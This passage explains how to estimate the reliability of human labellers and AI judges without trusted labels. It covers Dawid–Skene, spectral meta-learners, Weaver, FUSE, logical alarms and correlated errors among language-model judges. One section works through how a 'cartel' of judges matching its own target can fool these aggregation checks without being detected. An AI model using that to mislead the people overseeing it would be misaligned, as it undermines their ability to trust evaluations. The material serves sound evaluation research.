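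Suppose that right and wrong answers are equally common. A source with an accuracy of 0.9 labels an answer "correct", but three conditionally independent judges, each with an accuracy of 0.8, call it wrong. Each judge's verdict is 0.8/0.2 = 4 times as probable if the answer is wrong as if it is correct, so the three verdicts together are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as probable. The label is 0.9/0.1 = 9 times as probable if the answer is correct. The odds that the label is wrong are therefore 64 to 9, which is a probability of 64/73, or about 0.88.

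Together, the three judges outweigh the label at odds of 64 to 9, even though the label source is more accurate than any of them. Two judges would outweigh it narrowly, at 16 to 9, but one would not, at 4 to 9. If four fifths of all answers were correct, the odds against the label would fall to 64 to 36, a probability of 0.64 that it is wrong. If the three judges always made the same mistakes, they would count as one judge and would not outweigh the label.

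The model's estimates can replace agreement with the labels in the earlier formula for weighting votes. Raykar and colleagues show that each observer's weight then becomes

ln(α / (1 − α)) + ln(β / (1 − β)),

which is the logarithm of the odds of being right on positive items plus the same quantity for negative items. (Their verdicts are coded 1 and 0 instead of +1 and −1, which is why the two terms appear as a sum.)

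### How many observers are enough?

Two observers' verdicts are not enough to determine how reliable each observer is. Suppose half the answers are wrong, and an existing label and a judge agree on 82% of all answers. The label might always be right and the judge right 82% of the time. Or both might be right 90% of the time and make their mistakes independently, in which case they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the answers. If mistakes are equally common on right and wrong answers, both explanations predict the same frequency for every combination of verdicts, so collecting more answers would not help to tell them apart.

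Statisticians call the unknowns identified if, given unlimited items, only one set of values fits the data. R observers giving yes/no verdicts can produce 2^R combinations. The frequencies of these combinations add up to one, so only 2^R − 1 of them are independent. The unknowns are two error rates per observer and the share π, or 2R + 1 in total.

| Observers | Numbers from the data | Unknowns |
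|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 15 | 9 |

At least three observers are therefore needed, and the existing label can be one of them. Counting alone does not prove that the solution is unique, but *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* (2008) uses a theorem by Kruskal to show that three conditionally independent observers normally determine all the unknowns, except which class is which. With yes/no verdicts, this requires that both classes occur and that each observer's verdicts are related to the truth, so a judge that guesses at random does not count towards the three. With exactly three observers, there are as many unknowns as numbers to fit, so a close fit is no evidence that the observers were independent. With four or more, there are more numbers than unknowns, so independence can be checked.

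The exception about names matters because swapping the names "right" and "wrong" for the true classes, and adjusting the error rates to match, gives a second solution that makes the recorded verdicts exactly as probable as the first. In the worked example, the second solution gives the existing label a sensitivity of 0.07 instead of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.31 instead of 0.93. It describes observers who are mostly wrong, and only an assumption from outside the data can rule it out. The usual assumption is that most observers do better than chance, meaning that their sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1. Hui and Walter need to assume this only of the older test, which would probably not be in use otherwise.

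This assumption is much weaker than treating the labels as correct, but it only determines, once for the whole dataset, which group of answers counts as correct and which as wrong. It doesn't help with kinds of items that most observers get wrong. In the ten-item table of the first section, the two correct fractions and one truly wrong decimal received identical verdicts from the label and both judges, so the Dawid–Skene model has to treat all three answers alike.

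Some studies use only two observers and add other information. If the error rates of the human labels are already known, only three unknowns remain for the three numbers in the data, and Choi and colleagues derive the judge's error rates by inverting a two-by-two matrix. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran the Dawid–Skene model on two language models that classified code comments. It used 400 human labels to set the initial confusion matrices and added a prior in favour of correct verdicts. Two observers alone cannot identify the unknowns, so the estimates depend partly on the human labels and the prior, and any systematic error in those labels can carry over into the estimates.

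Asking one judge the same question several times does not produce independent verdicts, because a judge that misreads an item may misread it every time. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore models the correlation between repeated verdicts. Its method can work without trusted labels if the gap between the model's acceptance rates is wide enough. According to the paper, the result then depends more on modeling the errors correctly than it would with methods that use a random sample of trusted labels.

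### Two tests in two populations

Hui and Walter found a different way to estimate error rates with two observers, which in their case are diagnostic tests. They apply both tests to two populations with different disease rates. If each test has the same error rates in both populations, the data provide six independent numbers for estimating six unknowns (four error rates and two disease rates).

They tried this on two skin tests for tuberculosis, the established Mantoux test and the newer Tine test, using data from a school district in the southern United States and a sanatorium in Missouri.

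| Result | School district | Sanatorium |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only Tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Both tests negative | 528 | 367 |

Taking the Mantoux test as the truth makes the newer Tine test appear to give false alarms 9.2% of the time, because 37 of the sanatorium's 404 Mantoux-negative patients tested positive on the Tine test. Hui and Walter estimate the rate at 1.6%. By their figures, about 31 of those 37 patients had tuberculosis that the Mantoux test had missed, so their correct Tine results are counted as errors in the circular comparison.

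Hui and Walter could also check the estimated miss rates, because the sanatorium study included 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture. The Mantoux test had missed 3.0% of them and the Tine test 3.3%, close to the model's estimates of 3.4% and 3.1%. These patients could not be used to check the false alarm rates. The agreement is still reassuring, because this is not an easy case for the method. Hui and Walter consider independent errors a reasonable assumption for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but their example uses two skin tests.

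A developer could copy the design by applying an existing labelling process and one judge to answers from a weak model and a strong one. The share of wrong answers would differ, as the method requires. But the strong model's mistakes may well be harder to spot, and then the observers' error rates would also differ between the two models, which the method does not allow.

### Hard items, spammers and what the item contains

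The fixed confusion matrix is the least realistic part of the Dawid–Skene model. Raykar and colleagues admit that some radiologists are especially good at finding certain kinds of lesion, and that nearly all of them recognise an advanced cancer. Observers who find the same items easy or hard are not conditionally independent, even if they never influence one another.

*Whose Vote Should Count More*, by Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues, introduced a model called GLAD, which gives every item its own difficulty. The logarithm of the odds that a labeller is right equals the labeller's ability times the item's easiness. On a hopelessly ambiguous item, every labeller has a 50% chance of being right. A labeller with negative ability tends to give the wrong answer, so the model treats that labeller's votes as evidence for the opposite answer.

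A simulation in the paper shows why difficulty matters. Of 1,000 images, half were easy and everyone labelled them correctly. On the hard half, good labellers were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. Majority voting got 11.2% of the images wrong, the Dawid–Skene model 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. (The paper states that good labellers outnumbered bad ones by 25 to 1, but the ratio must be the other way round, since a majority of such good labellers would almost never be wrong.)

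Averaged over all the images, a bad labeller is right 77% of the time and a good one 97.5%. Using a single accuracy for each labeller therefore gives the good one about three times the weight of the bad one. On the hard images, where the weights matter, the ratio should be about 18 to 1. The Dawid–Skene model counts accuracy on easy items, which anyone can label, as evidence that a labeller's verdicts on hard items are reliable. When labellers are given different items, the model can also underrate a labeller, because someone given mostly hard items will look unreliable.

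GLAD also did well with real labellers. On 160 photographs of smiles, it agreed with two certified experts about whether the smile showed enjoyment in 78% of cases, against 72% for a majority vote. Another test used computer-rendered figures, so the researchers knew the right answers for certain, and GLAD was again more accurate than the majority. But it has to estimate an additional parameter, difficulty, for every item, and five or ten verdicts per item provide little data for that.

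Hovy and colleagues simplified the model. They were concerned about paid online workers who click through a task without reading it. In their model, MACE, an annotator either gives the true answer or "spams", which means choosing a label from a personal distribution that doesn't depend on the item, such as always picking the first option. The algorithm estimates how often each annotator spams. On 800 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, MACE recovered 93% of the expert labels, compared with 90% for a majority vote. When the 10% of items with the least certain answers were left out, MACE matched the expert labels on 95% of the rest.

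MACE can recover the right answers and still estimate the annotators' reliability poorly. On a dataset about word meanings, it matched 99% of the expert labels, as did a majority vote. But its trustworthiness estimates had a correlation of only 0.44 with the annotators' true proficiency, compared with 0.81 for a simple count of how often each annotator agreed with the others. Adding a prior that people either try or don't raised MACE's correlation to 0.90. The model also cannot represent an honest, systematic mistake. It would classify an annotator who carefully rejects every correct fraction as spamming on the fractions.

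Raykar and colleagues also used the content of the items. They wanted to train a program to recognise cancer in medical images from several radiologists' opinions, because a biopsy for every image would be expensive and invasive. Their method replaces the fixed share π with a separate probability for each image, which a classifier calculates from the image's features. In every round, the algorithm trains this classifier on the current class probabilities, and in the next round it combines the classifier's output with the radiologists' verdicts. The researchers report better results than from estimating the truth first and then training the classifier. The classifier's output in effect counts as an extra vote, but the classifier learned from the other observers, so if most of them reject a recognisable kind of correct answer, it can learn to reject it too.

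### Panels of AI judges

*SkillAggregation* applies this idea to language models. Sun, Kagrecha and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, GPT-2, to read each item and estimate the probability that a positive verdict is correct. They fitted this estimate and each judge's error rates together to predict all the judges' verdicts. Bayes' rule then combines GPT-2's estimate with the verdicts. The table gives the percentage of benchmark labels that each method matched, using panels of eight to ten small judges.

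| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | SkillAggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting invented facts in dialogue (HaluEval) | 76.2 | 76.8 | 81.1 |
| Spotting false answers (TruthfulQA) | 67.5 | 67.8 | 68.8 |
| Predicting which response people prefer (Chatbot Arena) | 63.9 | 64.7 | 64.4 |

Only the first gain is large, and about half of it has little to do with the judges' reliability, because GPT-2 reached 78.8% when trained just to imitate the majority vote. On Chatbot Arena, some weak judges consistently preferred whichever response came first. When Sun and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, the majority vote improved to 66.3%, and the Dawid–Skene model's lead over it shrank from 0.8 points to 0.1. Much of what the model had learned about these judges was apparently their order bias, which averaging over both orders removes.

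The method also needs some labelled data. Sun and colleagues used 250 labelled examples to choose its settings, and dropped judges that performed close to chance on a small labelled sample. With only 1,000 items to learn from, the method did not reliably beat a majority vote.

*AGORA* (Ahn, 2026) deals mainly with small samples. When judges give ratings from 1 to 5, for example, the Dawid–Skene model treats the ratings as five unrelated categories and must estimate 20 probabilities for each judge. AGORA instead assumes that every item has a quality somewhere on a continuous scale. It needs five parameters per judge: four thresholds that mark where the judge's rating moves up a step, and one number for how sharply the ratings respond to quality. AGORA also uses ratings on one criterion, such as coherence, to improve its estimates on related ones, such as relevance.

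Ahn drew 100 random panels of five judges from ten language models and measured how well the combined scores correlated with human ratings.

| Method | SummEval, 50 summaries | SummEval, all 1,600 | WMT22, 50 translations | WMT22, all 19,725 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

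With 50 items, the Dawid–Skene model did worse than a plain average, which has no parameters to estimate. With all the items it did better, and AGORA's lead over it became small. Ahn proves that the number of items AGORA needs to overtake the average falls with the square of the variation in the judges' reliability, as long as that variation is small. For yes/no verdicts, AGORA needs no fewer items than the Dawid–Skene model, since two categories have no order to exploit. A much simpler rule, averaging the ratings after dropping the judge that agrees least with the others, also comes close. It gave 0.538 on the 50 summaries and 0.452 on the 50 translations.

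These methods estimate reliability without treating the existing labels as true, but nearly all the results above measure success by agreement with existing labels, which penalises a method for correcting a benchmark's systematic errors. For SummEval, Ahn used the expert ratings, which Narayanan found differ sharply from the crowdworkers'. The simulations, computer-rendered figures and tuberculosis cultures provide firmer tests, but none of them involves language models judging difficult work.

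### Using the model's uncertainty

The Dawid–Skene model produces a probability for each item, which can also help people choose which verdicts to check. A common measure of uncertainty is the entropy of that probability, which is 1 bit at 50% and falls to 0 as the probability approaches 0% or 100%. In the example with odds of 64 to 9, the entropy is 0.54 bits. If the label source had also called the answer wrong, the entropy would be 0.02 bits.

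Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, tested this entropy measure on five benchmarks. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, the majority vote of 17 judges was wrong on about 23% of the items, but on only about 9% of the half with the lowest entropy. On HaluEval, the error rate fell from 19% to 12%. Compared with looking at how evenly the judges had split, entropy was clearly better at picking out errors on Chatbot Arena and slightly worse on MMLU.

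The model uses only the verdicts, so two items with the same verdicts from the same judges get the same entropy, even if the panel is right about one and wrong about the other. To distinguish such items, Ba and colleagues computed a score from each judge's confidence and whether it changed under different conditions, such as when two responses were shown in the opposite order. Among items with identical verdicts, the score ranked a wrong decision as riskier than a right one 69% of the time, while entropy can do no better than 50%. In one Chatbot Arena item, all 17 judges chose the response that the human rater had not preferred, but their confidence shifted so much when the order was swapped that the score placed the item among the riskiest. The score would still miss a mistake that all the judges make with steady confidence.

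## What do correlations between judges reveal?

The more accurate judges are, the more they tend to agree with one another. If their mistakes are independent, this relationship is exact, so a developer can calculate each judge's reliability from the correlations between verdicts. This method makes similar assumptions to the Dawid–Skene model, but it solves a few equations directly and needs no starting guess.

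### How accuracy produces covariance

Write each verdict as +1 or −1. The covariance of two judges is the average product of their verdicts minus the product of their average verdicts. It is positive if the judges agree more often than their separate tendencies to say "positive" would explain, and zero if their verdicts are unrelated. Parisi, Strino and colleagues (2013), in *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data*, proved that two conditionally independent judges i and j have the covariance

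cᵢⱼ = (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)(1 − b²).

Here p is a judge's balanced accuracy, and b is the class imbalance, meaning the share of truly positive items minus the share of truly negative ones.

The proof is short. A judge with sensitivity α and specificity β has an average verdict of 2α − 1 on truly positive items and 1 − 2β on truly negative ones. The gap between these averages is 2(α + β − 1), which equals 2(2p − 1). Within either class, independent judges have zero covariance. Their overall covariance therefore comes only from the fact that both judges' averages shift between the classes, and it equals the product of the two class shares and the two gaps. The shares are (1 + b)/2 and (1 − b)/2, so the covariance is

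(1 − b²)/4 × 2(2pᵢ − 1) × 2(2pⱼ − 1),

which simplifies to the formula above. A judge at chance has p = 0.5, so its covariance with every other judge is zero.

### Solving for three judges

A single covariance cannot separate two unknown accuracies, but three judges form three pairs. Multiplying judge 1's covariances with judges 2 and 3, and dividing by the covariance of 2 and 3, cancels everything that belongs to the other two judges:

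c₁₂ c₁₃ / c₂₃ = (2p₁ − 1)²(1 − b²).

The existing labels can be one of the three sources. Suppose that half the items are positive, so b = 0, and that the labels are right on 90% of items, judge E on 95% and judge F on 85%. Each source has the same error rate on both classes. The labels and E then agree on 86% of items, so their covariance is 0.86 − 0.14 = 0.72. The covariance is 0.56 for the labels and F, and 0.63 for E and F. For the labels, the formula gives 0.72 × 0.56 / 0.63 = 0.64. The square root is 0.8, so their accuracy is (1 + 0.8)/2 = 0.9. Dividing 0.72 and 0.56 by 0.8 gives 0.9 for E and 0.7 for F, or accuracies of 0.95 and 0.85.

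| Source | Agreement with the labels | Accuracy from the covariances |
|---|---|---|
| Existing labels | 100% | 90% |
| Judge E | 86% | 95% |
| Judge F | 78% | 85% |

Ordinary calibration would put E's accuracy at 86%, but we can tell from the covariances that E is more accurate than the labels, without knowing any of the correct answers.

The square root can be positive or negative, so the method needs the same outside assumption as the Dawid–Skene model, that most judges do better than chance.

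If b is unknown, the covariances still rank the judges correctly, because the factor 1 − b² affects every pair equally. But assuming b = 0 when it isn't makes the estimated accuracies too low. If 80% of the items were positive, for example, b would be 0.6, and labels that were 90% accurate would be estimated at 82%.

Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014), in *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, showed how to find b from the verdicts as well. They take three judges' deviations from their own average verdicts, multiply them and average the product over all items. If the judges are conditionally independent in threes, this three-way covariance is

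−2b(1 − b²)(2p₁ − 1)(2p₂ − 1)(2p₃ − 1).

The pairwise covariances already give each judge's v = (2p − 1)√(1 − b²). Dividing the three-way covariance by the product of the three v's leaves −2b/√(1 − b²), which depends only on b. When 80% of items are positive, v is 0.64 for the labels, 0.72 for E and 0.56 for F. The three-way covariance is −0.387 and the product of the v's is 0.258, so the ratio is −1.5, which gives b = 0.6.

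Jaffe and colleagues then recover sensitivity and specificity separately, using each judge's average verdict μ:

α = ½ [1 + μ + v√((1 − b)/(1 + b))]

β = ½ [1 − μ + v√((1 + b)/(1 − b))].

For the labels in this example, μ = 0.48 and v = 0.64, and both formulas give 0.9. With a finite number of items, the estimates are approximate, and halving their error requires about four times as many items.

### The spectral meta-learner

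Larger panels provide more pairs than unknowns. Ten judges, for example, form 45 pairs. Parisi and colleagues arrange the covariances in a square matrix with one row and one column per judge. If the judges are independent, each entry off the diagonal is the product of two numbers, one for each judge. A matrix made entirely of such products has rank one, and the entries of its leading eigenvector are proportional to those numbers, which are themselves proportional to 2p − 1. Sorting the entries therefore ranks the judges by balanced accuracy. The diagonal entries are each judge's covariance with itself, which depends on how often the judge labels items positive and not directly on its accuracy, so Parisi and colleagues replace them with values estimated from the other entries.

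Their spectral meta-learner (SML) is a vote weighted by the eigenvector's entries. These weights are proportional to the optimal log-odds weights only when p is close to 0.5. For judges with p = 0.99 and p = 0.6, the log-odds weights have a ratio of about 11 to 1, but the SML weights have a ratio of about 5 to 1. SML can therefore give too little weight to one excellent judge on a weak panel.

Parisi and colleagues simulated 100 independent judges with balanced accuracies between 0.3 and 0.8, each grading 600 items. The most accurate judge had the largest eigenvector entry in at least 80% of the runs, and one of the five largest in more than 99%. SML was clearly more accurate than a majority vote, and starting EM from SML's verdicts improved them only a little.

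They also tested the method on 17 real datasets, with 33 standard machine-learning programs as the judges. The tasks included classifying breast tumours and predicting whether a share price would rise. Share prices are a useful test because the correct answer comes from the market's records rather than from an annotator who might make the same mistakes as the programs.

In the datasets where errors were nearly independent, the leading eigenvector accounted for more than 80% of the matrix's total variance, and SML did about as well as EM. In another group of datasets, where the typical program barely beat chance, the leading eigenvector accounted for only about half the variance. There, EM sometimes reached a poor solution when it started from a majority vote, but not when it started from SML. On collections of song tags and Enron emails, many programs made identical errors. EM still did at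 least as well from SML as from a majority vote, though this comparison does not show that either result was good.

Jaffe and colleagues improved the vote by putting their estimates of sensitivity and specificity into the full log-odds formula. They tested this on telescope data, where ten programs had to separate gamma rays from background. Balanced accuracy was about two percentage points higher than with SML, with an improvement in every one of the 30 runs. They found similar gains on four other datasets.

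### Judges that follow another target

The covariances show how closely judges track something in common, which need not be the truth. Parisi and colleagues studied deliberate manipulation by a "cartel", a group of judges that try to match a target of their own. The same mathematics applies to judges that have innocently learned the same flawed labelling convention. We call the cartel's members copiers and the other judges honest.

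Let q be a copier's balanced accuracy at matching the target, and t the target's own balanced accuracy against the truth. If the copiers err independently around their target, the covariances are:

| Pair | Covariance |
|---|---|
| Two honest judges | (2pᵢ − 1)(2pⱼ − 1)(1 − b²) |
| Two copiers | (2qᵢ − 1)(2qⱼ − 1)(1 − b²) |
| An honest judge and a copier | (2pᵢ − 1)(2qⱼ − 1)(2t − 1)(1 − b²) |

The cartel theorem states that the off-diagonal entries now match a matrix of rank two, with two eigenvectors instead of one. If the target is unrelated to the truth, t = 0.5 and the covariance between the groups is zero, so each eigenvector has nonzero entries for only one group. Each group's eigenvalue is (1 − b²) times a sum over its members, of (2p − 1)² for the honest group and (2q − 1)² for the copiers. SML uses only the eigenvector with the larger eigenvalue, so it gives the other group no weight.

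Suppose that half the items are positive and that four honest judges are each right 80% of the time. Each judge adds 0.6² = 0.36 to the honest group's eigenvalue. Copiers that match an unrelated target 90% of the time add 0.8² = 0.64 each. The last two columns below give the share of items each vote labels correctly, with ties broken at random.

| Panel | Honest eigenvalue | Copiers' eigenvalue | SML | Majority vote |
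|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 honest, 2 copiers | 1.44 | 1.28 | 90% | 82% |
| 4 honest, 3 copiers | 1.44 | 1.92 | 50% | 76% |

Adding the third copier reverses the result. The copiers are still a minority, but they follow their target more consistently than the honest judges follow the truth, so SML gives weight only to them and does no better than chance. Parisi and colleagues' main cartel simulation stayed below this threshold. It had 33 copiers among 100 judges, and SML was still much more accurate than a majority vote. But these copiers matched their target only 70% of the time, which by the formula gives them an eigenvalue of about 5.3, against roughly 6.3 for the honest judges. In further runs, SML and every other method they tested failed once the cartel was too large.

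A flawed labelling convention is usually right on most items. Suppose there are four honest judges and three copiers, as before, and the target is right 90% of the time. The covariance is 0.36 between honest judges, 0.64 between copiers, and 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.384 between an honest judge and a copier. The leading eigenvector of the theorem's matrix, which has 0.36 and 0.64 on its diagonal, gives each honest judge a weight of 1 and each copier a weight of about 1.38. The three copiers have a combined weight of about 4.14, so they outvote the four honest judges even on items where all four are right and a simple majority vote would be correct.

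The margin is narrow and depends on the diagonal of the covariance matrix. Parisi and colleagues' procedure for estimating the diagonal gives each copier a weight of 1.34, so the copiers outvote the honest judges by 4.03 to 4. If a developer leaves the raw variances on the diagonal, each copier's weight is 1.24 and the honest judges win by 4 to 3.73.

Measured against the truth, a copier is right 82% of the time, slightly more often than an honest judge. If weights were proportional to the judges' actual values of 2p − 1, an honest judge would get 1 and a copier 1.07, so three copiers could not outvote four honest judges who agreed. SML overrates the copiers because it treats their agreement about the target's mistakes as evidence of accuracy. Over all items, the SML vote is right 91% of the time and a majority vote 94%. On the tenth of items where the convention is wrong, which an overseer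 most needs to catch, SML is right 23% of the time and the majority 52%.

With enough items, a developer could notice that something was wrong, because a rank-one matrix would require a covariance of 0.48 between the groups, not 0.384. A quick check could easily miss this, since the leading eigenvector still accounts for 90% of the variance, more than the 80% that Parisi and colleagues found in datasets with nearly independent errors. Even a developer who discovered both groups could not tell from the verdicts which one tracks the truth. The verdicts would look identical if the three copiers were tracking the truth and the four honest judges were tracking a target that is right 90% of the time.

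### Weak supervision for AI judges

A language model that attempts a question many times often produces at least one correct answer, but picking it out is difficult. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) presents Weaver, a system for doing this. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct wrote 100 responses to each question, and up to 33 judges scored them. Some judges were language models following instructions, and others were reward models, which developers train to score responses. Weaver combines the scores using weak supervision, a family of methods for combining many unreliable sources of labels. It converts the scores to yes/no verdicts, drops poor judges, and estimates the remaining judges' error rates by fitting them to how often each pair of judges gives each combination of verdicts. Like Parisi and colleagues' method, it assumes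 conditional independence.

Weaver still needs some labels to estimate quantities such as the overall share of correct responses. It uses correct answers for 1% of the test questions, or about five to ten questions. Pairwise verdicts do not determine that share, for the same reason they do not determine b. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also explored fitting separate models to easier and harder questions, but they sorted the questions by the observed ratio of correct to incorrect responses, which also requires labels to calculate.

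Averaged over four benchmarks, the first response was correct 68.4% of the time, the most common answer 72.2%, and the response Weaver picked 87.7%. Perfect selection would have reached 91.9%. Not all of this gain comes from the weights. Saad-Falcon and colleagues' table includes a plain average of ten reward models, which scored 69.1%, but a plain average over the larger pool of judges does much better. Lee, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, ran both methods on the same data. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, the plain average reached 92.4% and Weaver 93.4%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figures were 57.6% and 64.1%. (Saad-Falcon and colleagues had reported 72.1% for Weaver on GPQA Diamond.)

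Lee and colleagues also tried Jaffe and colleagues' label-free method on these judges, using five benchmarks and responses from two models. It did worse than a plain average in seven of the ten combinations. They attribute this to judges whose errors are not independent, and devised a label-free test for this. If the errors of every three judges are independent, the three-way covariance of judges i, j and k divided by the covariance of i and j equals −2b(2pₖ − 1), which depends only on judge k. If replacing i and j with other judges changes this ratio by more than chance would explain, the judges are not independent.

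Their method, FUSE, chooses a cut-off for each judge's score that keeps these ratios as constant as possible. It then applies Jaffe and colleagues' equations to groups of three judges, averages the resulting probabilities and uses them to train the final weights. FUSE beat Weaver in five of the ten combinations, although it used no labels and Weaver had labels for 5% of the questions. The gain was small on 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark whose answer key contains many errors. FUSE picked a correct response 54.3% of the time, compared with 51.2% for Weaver and 52.1% for a random choice.

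Judges can produce constant ratios without being independent. In the example with four honest judges and three copiers, positive and negative items are equally common and every error rate is the same for both classes. All the three-way covariances are therefore zero, and the test doesn't detect the copying. This matters because Lee and colleagues propose, as future work, finding errors in answer keys by comparing the keys with FUSE's estimates. If most of the judges had learned a key's mistakes, the estimates would tend to match them.

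### Alarms that need no assumption about errors

In *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024) asked what users can conclude without assuming anything about how judges err. If two judges give opposite verdicts on an item, at least one is wrong. By the same reasoning, counting verdicts across a whole test can prove that at least one judge falls below a chosen standard. In their example, a judge must be right about more than half of the answers that are actually wrong and more than half of those that are actually right.

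Three language models graded 281 answers that PaLM 2, a Google model, gave to arithmetic problems. The first two columns of figures show what a user without an answer key would see, and the last two show how well the judges did.

| Judge | Called wrong | Called right | Caught, of 237 wrong answers | Accepted, of 44 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 146 | 135 | 57% | 77% |
| Mistral Large | 27 | 254 | 11% | 98% |
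| GPT-4 Turbo | 234 | 47 | 89% | 48% |

Mistral Large labeled only 27 answers as wrong, so it can have identified more than half of the truly wrong answers only if there are at most 53 of them. GPT-4 Turbo labeled only 47 answers as right, so it can meet the same standard for truly right answers only if there are at most 93. Those limits add up to 146 answers, but there were 281, so at least one of the two judges must fall short.

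The counts do not show which judge failed the standard. Both did, though GPT-4 Turbo only narrowly. A user who knew from another source that PaLM 2 had made more than 53 mistakes could have identified Mistral Large as a failing judge. The alarm also misses a great deal. Mistral Large overlooked 89% of the wrong answers, but comparing it with Claude Haiku does not trigger the alarm, because the two judges' totals are compatible with both meeting the standard.

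*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) extends the method to judges with more than two possible verdicts, such as preferring one response, preferring the other or calling a tie. It also explains why comparing verdicts item by item helps. Suppose two judges each choose the first response ten times and call a tie ten times, but never give the same verdict on the same item. Their totals are identical and raise no alarm. But if both judges were right on more than half of the items, they would both be right, and therefore agree, on at least one. Since they never agree, at least one of them is right on no more than half of the items.

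The same logic limits how accurate human experts can be. If two experts agree on 80% of items, at least one is wrong on each of the others, so their error rates total at least 20% and at least one of them is wrong 10% of the time or more. In *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* (2025), Corrada-Emmanuel argues that researchers who build answer keys from experts' votes should report what the experts' disagreements imply about their accuracy. Disagreements give only an upper limit on accuracy, because two experts who always agree could both be wrong every time.

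The calculation can also include an existing answer key as another judge. If two judges alone trigger no alarm but adding the key does, the key or the judges may be at fault, and the counts are not enough to tell which. If the judges and the key all make the same mistakes, they won't disagree, so there will be no alarm.

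## What happens when judges share the same mistakes?

In an earlier example, three independent judges, each right 80% of the time, disputed a label from a source that was right 90% of the time. The odds that the label was wrong were 64 to 9, a probability of 0.88. If the three judges instead run on the same language model and always give the same verdict, the odds fall to 4 to 9 and the probability to 0.31. A reviewer would see three votes against the label in both cases, but should overrule it only in the first.

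Real panels lie between these extremes. One way to place them is to ask how many independent judges would be worth as much as the panel. Suppose that k judges' errors all have the same variance, and that the errors of any two judges have a correlation of φ. The average of their errors then has (1 + (k − 1)φ)/k times the variance of one judge's error. For n independent judges the factor would be 1/n, so the panel is worth

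n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

effective votes, a formula from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If φ = 0.39, three judges are worth 1.7 votes. As a rough guide, the odds against the label are then 4^1.7 to 9, or about 10 to 9, so the judges barely outweigh it. Adding more judges with the same correlation never raises n above 1/φ, which here is about 2.6.

### Nine judges, two votes

The value of 0.39 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven companies. The judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the most common human label. The formula gives 2.18 effective votes for all nine judges and an average of 1.96 for five of them. Rewording the instructions made almost no difference.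 Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the figure to 1.94.

Kohli expected nine independent judges to all be wrong on fewer than one of 1,000 items, but the actual judges were all wrong on 51. They were unanimous on 319 items, and their verdict was wrong on 9.1% of those, compared with about 0.02% for independent judges. A developer who replaces labels whenever a panel is unanimous would therefore introduce far more errors than if the judges were independent.

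Kohli repeated the test on two similar datasets and on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Vote weighted by measured accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
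| Simulated independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The simulated judges have the same error rates as the real ones, including higher rates on items on which the human annotators disagreed. The Dawid–Skene model beat a majority vote on AlphaNLI, lost to it on MNLI and made almost no difference elsewhere. Weights based on the human labels hardly helped either. On three of the four datasets, the best single judge beat every vote in the table, but a developer needs labels to identify that judge.

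Some of these shared errors may be errors in the labels. Of the 51 items that all nine judges got "wrong", 36 came from the third of the dataset on which people disagreed most. On 22 of them, the most common human label had less than half the votes. Kohli also estimated the effective votes of ten-person panels by drawing labels at random from the recorded human answers. The simulated people cannot influence one another, yet ten were worth only 4.0 to 5.8 votes, because everyone is more likely to depart from the majority on a disputed item. So the formula counts ambiguity as shared error. But ambiguity doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

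Kohli avoided the newer RewardBench 2, on which Li's panel of 174 judges did well. Some of the benchmark's correctness labels come from language models, including a consensus of GPT-4o and Claude on factual questions. Judges from the same families would gain points for sharing those models' mistakes.

### Accurate models and lenient judges

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested 71 models for shared errors on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when they came from different companies.

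Errors in an answer key could produce part of this trend. Suppose that 3% of a four-option key is wrong and that two models make independent mistakes. If each model knows 70% of the answers, they will agree on about 40% of the questions where the key marks both wrong. If each knows 95%, they will agree on about 89%, because on most of those questions both models gave the correct answer and the key is wrong. Kim and colleagues' measure therefore can't distinguish mistakes that accurate models share from mistakes in the key.

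Another test used one model's answers in place of the key, making that model the judge. This made less accurate models look better than they were, because a wrong answer counted as correct whenever the judge had made the same mistake. It also made more accurate models look worse, because their correct answers were marked wrong on questions the judge had missed.

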